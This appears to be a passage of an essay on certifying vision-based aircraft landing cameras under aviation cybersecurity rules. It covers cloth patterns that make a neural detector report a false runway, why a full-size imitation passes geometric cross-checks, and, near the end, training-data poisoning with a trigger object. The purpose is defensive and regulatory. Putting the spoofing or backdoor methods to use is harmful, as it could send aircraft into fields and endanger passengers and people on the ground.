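The applicant describes the work in a security plan. The *DO-326B/ED-202A Trusted Aerospace Cybersecurity Framework Guide* from LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, compares this plan to any other certification plan, except that it covers only security. For the landing camera, the plan should name the team responsible for deceptive scenes, because otherwise each department may leave them to another, as can happen with a doctored road sign.

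The next step is to define the security perimeter. According to LDRA, engineers look for connections to external devices or networks. For each connection, they ask whether the device is trusted, how it proves its identity and how it shares data, and they draw diagrams of the data flows. For the landing camera, they would find the cable from the camera to the detector's computer, the link to the autopilot, and the maintenance port through which mechanics load a new version of the detector. They would probably miss the lens, because it connects to no device. The Ministero della Difesa's directive for Italian military aircraft similarly requires makers to analyse any device that "exchanges data with the avionic system", which would not include a field.

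To cover physical spoofing, engineers can easily add an arrow from the scene to the lens in the system diagram and mark it as untrusted. They can't authenticate this input in the usual way, because a real runway carries no credentials for the camera to check. But with the arrow in the diagram, designers have to consider how a false input would affect the systems downstream.

The applicant also has to describe the security environment, including assumptions about outside organisations. The maker might assume that somebody inspects the land under the approach every morning. An airport can do that inside its fence, but may have no right to enter a farm two kilometres away. The Italian ministry has a sensible rule that if an interface lies outside a maker's contract but could create a risk, the maker should either deal with it or tell the customer. Under that rule, an airline would at least know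 that its landing system depends on somebody inspecting the land.

### How severe a wrong runway position is

The process works best at this step, because severity doesn't depend on what caused the wrong position. The Italian ministry uses the same severity scale for threat conditions as for failure conditions. So if a software fault that steers an airliner into a field would be rated catastrophic, a piece of cloth with the same effect would be too.

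*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a research report for the FAA, assesses a closely comparable case, an imaginary system that uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The report rates "hazardously misleading" steering data as catastrophic, which calls for the highest development level, A. It gives the same rating to a complete loss of the data, presumably because an aircraft already rolling down the runway has little time to switch to anything else.

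On final approach the two conditions differ more. The crew can usually abandon the landing if the camera stops working, but they may not know they need to if it reports a false runway. Suppose the false runway lies 1,500 metres short of the real one and the aircraft comes out of cloud 60 metres above the ground. On a three-degree path at 140 knots, it would touch down in about 16 seconds. An alert crew in daylight might well recover in that time, but an applicant could hardly rely on that, so "catastrophic" seems the right class.

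Designers can also aim to make the landing camera lose its output rather than give a false one. The system that Paul and colleagues describe has a filter in front of each neural network to reject unusual images. If a similar filter caught the white pattern, the camera would lose its output, and the attack would prevent a landing instead of having a catastrophic effect.

Paul and colleagues listed two failures of the network itself, one caused by ordinary distortions missing from the training data and the other by changes such as a newly calibrated sensor. Neither involves an attacker, which is reasonable because this was a safety assessment and they didn't claim that the list was complete. The security process would have to add failures that an attacker causes deliberately.

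### Describing the attack

A threat scenario explains how an attacker could bring about the threat condition. *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems*, an introduction by the consultancy DMD Solutions, divides a scenario into five parts. The landing camera example fits them fairly easily.

| Part of the scenario | Entry for the white pattern |
|---|---|
| Attack source | someone who wants to cause a crash or disrupt an airport |
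| Attack vector | cloth on the ground, which the camera sees through its lens |
| Attack path | from the image to the detector, then the runway position, then the autopilot |
| Security measures | comparison with other sensors and a map, and the crew's own view |
| Effect | a wrong runway position with no warning |

The middle of the attack path is hard to analyse when it runs through a neural network. With malware, an analyst can usually follow the attack from one program to the next and find the missing check. A neural network has no line of code where such a check is missing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the general problem that engineers do not specify a neural network's behaviour, so they cannot trace it directly to requirements as they do for ordinary software. In practice, they often only test the network on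 images held out from training, which, according to the paper, is not enough for an assurance case.

An analyst can still write the scenario by treating the detector as a single component that might output any runway position for any image. This approach is crude but useful for testing the system.

### Estimating the level of threat

EASA describes risk as a combination of severity and the difficulty of the attack. During the consultation on the European rule, the engine maker Rolls-Royce asked what units an applicant should use and whether the safety limit of 10⁻⁹ would still apply. EASA referred the company to a table in ED-203A, which is not free to read.

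The Italian ministry's method is public, so readers can see how it would apply to the landing camera. The ministry recognises that an attack "is not the result of a random process", but it still needs an estimate, so it suggests rating the attacker's capability and the system's exposure from "very low" to "very high" and looking up the combination in a matrix.

Anyone can put something in the landing camera's view. If its exposure is therefore rated very high, the matrix rates an attack by somebody of very low capability with a roll of white cloth as "likely", the second-highest of five levels. For an attacker of medium capability, the rating rises to "frequent", the highest. The landing camera would fail straight away, because the ministry's worked example already calls for more protection for a combination that is both less severe and less likely than this.

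That result is too harsh if it is based on access alone. Anyone can lay out cloth, but few people can make a pattern that works on an unfamiliar detector, and the field experiments suggest that many patterns fail. The ministry's exposure rating partly allows for this, because it can include the system's architecture, known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms as well as its openness to the outside. If good cross-checks reduced the exposure to "low", the likelihood rating would fall to "unlikely" for an attacker of low capability and to "occasional" for one of high capability.

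A method designed for deceptive scenes would give less weight to access and more to what an attacker finds hard, such as learning how the detector behaves, making a pattern that works as the aircraft moves, and leaving it in place without anyone removing it.

The security process would also have to account for how far an attack can spread. Martini's training slides equate a cyberattack on an aircraft with sabotage, but list remote execution and the ability to spread as added concerns. The cloth has neither feature, since somebody has to carry it to one field and risk being caught. The pattern's design, however, is a file that people can copy. If someone published a design that worked, the level of threat would rise the same day at every airport where aircraft with that detector land.

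The ministry also suggests bringing attacks into the safety figures by adding an allowance to the number of catastrophic conditions. I find this less convincing than the matrix would be, even with its faults.

For large airplanes, the assumed number of conditions rises from 100 to 110. If engineers divide a fixed accident limit equally among the conditions, each condition's share shrinks by about 9 percent. This slightly stricter limit on component failures does not address a threat that has no stable rate. The ministry acknowledges that it has no technical basis for setting the number in advance and relies on engineering judgement.

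### Protecting the autopilot from a fooled detector

Encryption and passwords don't affect the light that reaches the lens, and the experiments give little reason to rely on a more robustly trained detector alone. The remaining defense is to check the detector's output before the autopilot acts on it.

One kind of check uses the geometry of the runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that finds the runway's four corners in the image. The system calculates the aircraft's position from the corners, then tests how well they fit that position. If one corner is badly wrong, the four will not match the known shape of the runway from any position.

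*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by calculating a protection level, which is how large an error could remain after the check. If the protection level exceeds the error the operation can tolerate, the system signals that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

The method can only handle so many wrong corners. Each corner supplies two measurements, its horizontal and vertical position in the image. To detect k wrong corners out of n, the remaining ones must be enough to work out the aircraft's position and orientation, which together have m unknowns:

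2(n − k) ≥ m

With four corners and six unknowns, k can be at most 1. If other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns remain and k can be 2. A false runway moves all four corners, which exceeds both limits.

The mathematics also shows why a good imitation would pass. Let H describe how a small change in the aircraft's position or orientation moves the corners in the image, and let f be the error that an attack adds to them. The check looks at whatever part of f no change of position could explain. If the attack happens to produce

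f = H·d

then nothing is left over for the check to find, and the calculated position is wrong by exactly d. A full-size copy of the runway in the wrong place does just this. The corners fit together perfectly because they belong to a runway of the right shape.

The check is still worth having, since a crude pattern might leave corners that don't fit. But one piece of cloth can make all four corners wrong at once, whereas Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners go wrong independently and leave it to future work to measure how often that happens.

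The better check compares the camera's estimate with a source that doesn't depend on images of the ground. Suppose an aircraft is 300 metres up on a three-degree path towards the false runway. The camera gives a distance of about 5.7 km to the runway, while GPS and an airport map give 7.2 km. The 1.5 km difference is far larger than the normal error of either, so the system can reject the camera's estimate.

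If GPS is unavailable or false, the aircraft can fall back on its inertial system, which tracks motion without outside signals. These systems typically drift by about one nautical mile an hour, so half an hour after losing GPS the position may be wrong by about 900 metres. The check would still detect a false runway 1,500 metres short, but might miss one 500 metres short.

The Italian ministry requires that no single vulnerability can lead to a catastrophic event. A landing system with three cameras that run the same detector does not meet this requirement, because one pattern may fool all three. Pairing a camera with an independent position check does meet it, at least in principle, because an attacker would have to defeat both.

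The arrangement also makes the assurance requirements easier to meet. DO-356A grades security measures by assurance level, from 0 to 3, and the ministry wants software that protects against catastrophic effects to meet development level A. The draft machine learning standard only goes up to level C. Comparing two positions needs only conventional software, which engineers already know how to develop to level A, so the maker can rely mostly on that comparison for protection.

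### Testing that tries to defeat the protection

EASA expects applicants to verify their protections through analysis, robustness testing, inspections and reviews. Where necessary, they also have to test from an adversary's point of view. LDRA's list of techniques includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and scanning for known vulnerabilities. A scan compares the software with a catalogue of published flaws, which wouldn't include the white pattern.

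A closer equivalent in engineering is falsification, an automated search for conditions under which a system breaks its requirements. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) applied it to a camera-based landing system for a small twin-engined airplane in a flight simulator. They wrote requirements for a proper landing, checked them against data from real flights, and used a search program to look for landings that violated them. A manufacturer could extend such a search to objects on the ground.

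It is hard for the maker to know when to stop searching for scenes that fool the detector, because one may exist even if a million attempts find none. EASA's goal for the assessment allows either a system with no identifiable vulnerabilities or one whose vulnerabilities nobody can exploit to create an unacceptable hazard. A learned detector probably can't meet the first condition.

The second is more promising, and it doesn't require searching through scenes. Testers can assume that the detector has already been fooled and feed false runway positions into the rest of the system. A runway position has only a few values, compared with millions in an image, so testers can cover the possible errors fairly thoroughly. They would include positions that are wrong from the first detection and positions that drift slowly away from the true one. If the cross-check catches every dangerous error, it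 matters much less which piece of cloth might have caused it.

This answers the manufacturers' objection that they cannot examine every field under an approach path, because the test doesn't require them to. But the test assumes that the other sensors are still accurate, so it has to be repeated for attacks that affect two sources together, such as a false runway combined with forged GPS.

A smaller problem is that security tests might be run on equipment that doesn't match the approved design. The FAA wanted all security tests to use matching, or "conformed", equipment, but EASA replied that it isn't always available and left the matter to ED-203A. This matters for a learned detector because two versions with the same code but different training can fail on different patterns.

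### When someone finds a new pattern

After an aircraft enters service, EASA still expects its maker to assess threats that nobody foresaw and, if one is unacceptable, to tell operators and the authority how to reduce the risk.

If the new threat is a software flaw, the maker can usually correct a few lines of code and test the parts that depend on them. A weakness in a learned detector can't be traced to particular lines. The maker can add pictures of the new pattern to the training data and retrain the detector, but this changes its internal numbers throughout. Retraining may fix the weakness and introduce another, and the evidence from earlier tests no longer fully applies. This makes it harder to strike the balance the Italian ministry already asks for between installing security patches and preserving the assurance of approved software.

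In the meantime, airlines could stop using the camera for landing at certain airports, or use it only when the crew can see the runway. The authorities could also remove the cloth, which is much easier than removing malware from a fleet.

Investigators would also need help telling deliberate spoofing from innocent causes. EASA tells manufacturers to consider whether a reported occurrence came from an IUEI, but a pattern meant to deceive a camera and a farmer's plastic sheeting might leave identical traces in the aircraft's data. A recording of the camera's images would show what was on the ground, but not why somebody put it there.

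### Moving the process to missile warning

An aircraft's missile warning system scans for signs of an approaching missile, such as the heat of its motor. It alerts the crew and may release countermeasures automatically. Other systems use satellites and ground radars to detect attacks on whole countries. Like the landing camera, both increasingly raise the question of whether software has correctly interpreted what a sensor detected.

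The Italian directive shows how a military authority can build on DO-326A. It applies to aircraft and their ground support systems but doesn't specifically address missile warning, so anyone applying the process to missile warning has to extrapolate. Three assumptions in the definition of IUEI make that difficult.

The first part of the definition that would have to change is its reference to the aircraft. A satellite or a ground radar has no airworthiness to protect, and its errors may harm people thousands of kilometres away, so for these systems the definition would need to name something else to protect.

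A warning system on board an aircraft at least meets that condition, but the requirement of a safety effect divides its errors oddly. A false alarm can endanger the aircraft directly if the crew manoeuvres sharply near the ground, whereas the harm after a missed launch comes from the missile. The Italian ministry separates an aircraft's airworthiness from its performance and its ability to complete a mission. Under that division, a false alarm could be an airworthiness problem and a missed launch mainly a performance problem, although both come from the same detector and often from the same setting.

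Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed missiles but increases false alarms, so designers have to consider the two errors together. An opponent can also use false alarms to make crews miss a real launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a system raises a false alarm on one flight in 100 and that a real launch occurs on one flight in 10,000. Even if the system detects every launch, only about 1 percent of its alarms are real. If an opponent causes false alarms on one flight in ten, the share falls to about 0.1 percent. Crews may then ignore the system or turn it off, as airline pilots did with attacked systems in the simulator study.

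The third assumption is that deception is rare. An airliner may never encounter a deliberately faked runway, but a military warning system exists because somebody may fire at the aircraft, and that person has every reason to deceive the system. In wartime, engineers would always rate the likelihood of an attempt at the top of the scale, so the rating would no longer help them decide which threats to deal with first.

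The Italian directive doesn't fill this gap. Where intelligence about the threat is missing, it gives a minimum list of attacks to consider, which includes malware, altered firmware and injected data but not deceptive scenes. The section on missions goes beyond safety and has its own scale, from minor effects to an aborted mission. But it leaves out electromagnetic activities that make equipment misbehave, which the ministry treats as supporting cyber operations.

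American joint doctrine similarly distinguishes cyberspace operations, which pursue their objectives in or through computer networks, from electromagnetic warfare, which uses electromagnetic or directed energy and includes deceiving an opponent's sensors. A military engineer would therefore probably refer the deception of a warning sensor to electronic warfare specialists, much as a civil aviation engineer might refer the white pattern to airport security. Unlike airport security, the electronic warfare specialists expect to receive such problems. Designing sensors to resist deception and testing them against it in realistic conditions are established military practices.

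Parts of the civil process would still be useful. The rule against single vulnerabilities applies to warning systems as well as landing cameras, and so does testing that starts from a detector somebody has already fooled. Malware in the warning computer and forged messages on its data links fit the existing definition. But the results would be hard to share. The ministry suggests classifying specific vulnerabilities and their effects as secret, so a company that sold related detectors to airlines and air forces might be unable to use what it learned from one group of customers in its work for the other.

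### Three ways to assign the duty

The most direct remedy is to reword the definition. A version that covered deceptive scenes might read as follows:

> An intentional unauthorized electronic interaction is a circumstance or event that could affect the safety of an aircraft and results from a person's deliberate act to (a) access, use, disclose, deny, disrupt, modify or destroy information or system interfaces without authorization, or (b) use signals, energy, objects or surfaces to mislead a sensor or receiver, or the software that interprets its output, without touching the aircraft. The aircraft need not be the target. The term includes malware and forged data. It excludes physical damage, and energy that stops equipment from working, unless the equipment then gives false information without warning. "Electronic" describes the equipment affected, not the means of attack.

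The phrase about the target includes an airliner that flies through GPS spoofing meant for somebody else. The condition about touching the aircraft excludes ordinary sabotage. In 1996 an Aeroperú Boeing 757 crashed after workers left tape over the ports that measure outside air pressure, which gave the crew false altitudes and speeds. That was an accident, but without the condition, deliberately taping over the ports would count as an electronic interaction.

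| Case | Does the new wording include it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A: hidden software swaps the camera's image | yes | it modifies information |
| B: a transmitter sends a false runway position | yes | the message is forged data |
| C: a projector shines a runway outline into the lens | yes | it misleads a sensor's software |
| C: a lamp whites out the picture | only if the system gives false information without warning | otherwise the energy merely stops the camera from working |
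| D: someone lays out cloth to imitate a runway | yes | an object misleads the software |
| A farmer covers a field with white sheeting | no | nobody meant to mislead a sensor |
| False runway lights fool a pilot but no equipment | no | a pilot is not a sensor |

The new wording handles all four entry points, but it has an odd result, shown in the last row. The same lights would be an IUEI if the aircraft had a landing camera but not if it relied on the pilot's eyes. The wording also removes most of the meaning of "electronic" and would apply to every sensor on the aircraft at once. Two standards bodies and at least two regulators would have to agree to it, and they have not yet settled whether the current definition should use "such as" or "or". The new wording would change little for missile warning, because it still requires an aircraft and an effect on that aircraft's safety.

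Making sensor deception a separate class of threat would be less disruptive. The Italian ministry set a precedent by placing intentional electromagnetic interference alongside IUEI and treating it separately. Regulators could keep the severity classes and the rule against single vulnerabilities, and write a new method for judging the level of threat. "Electronic" would keep its usual meaning, and makers of aircraft without such detectors could ignore the addition.

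People would still argue about which class a forged landing beam belonged to, but the argument would matter less if the manufacturer had to assess the beam either way. The main weakness is that the European rule and the FAA's proposal require protection from IUEI, so a new class would have no legal force until a regulator amended the rule or issued a special condition.

The remaining choice is to leave deception to another specification. For civil aircraft, this could be a performance standard for landing cameras, much as receiver standards deal with GPS spoofing, or the general safety rule, 1309. John Connolly of Atkins suggested adding unauthorized electronic interactions to 1309, and EASA replied that it might propose adding a reference to the security rule in a future amendment. That reference alone wouldn't cover deception of the landing camera, because the security rule is itself written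 in terms of IUEI.

For the landing camera, a separate class seems the best of the three, starting with a special condition for the first aircraft that needs one. It would make the maker responsible for the whole path from the lens to the autopilot, which a supplier's equipment standard can't easily do. For missile warning, the performance specification is the better place. It can set limits for false alarms and missed launches together and treat an opponent's deception as a normal operating condition.

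Whichever document covers deception, some attacks will combine electronic tampering with physical deception. For example, an attacker might corrupt a detector's training data so that the detector behaves normally until a particular object appears in view. The security process covers the corrupted data, but someone else may be responsible for the object. One team needs to be responsible for both, because neither looks especially dangerous alone.
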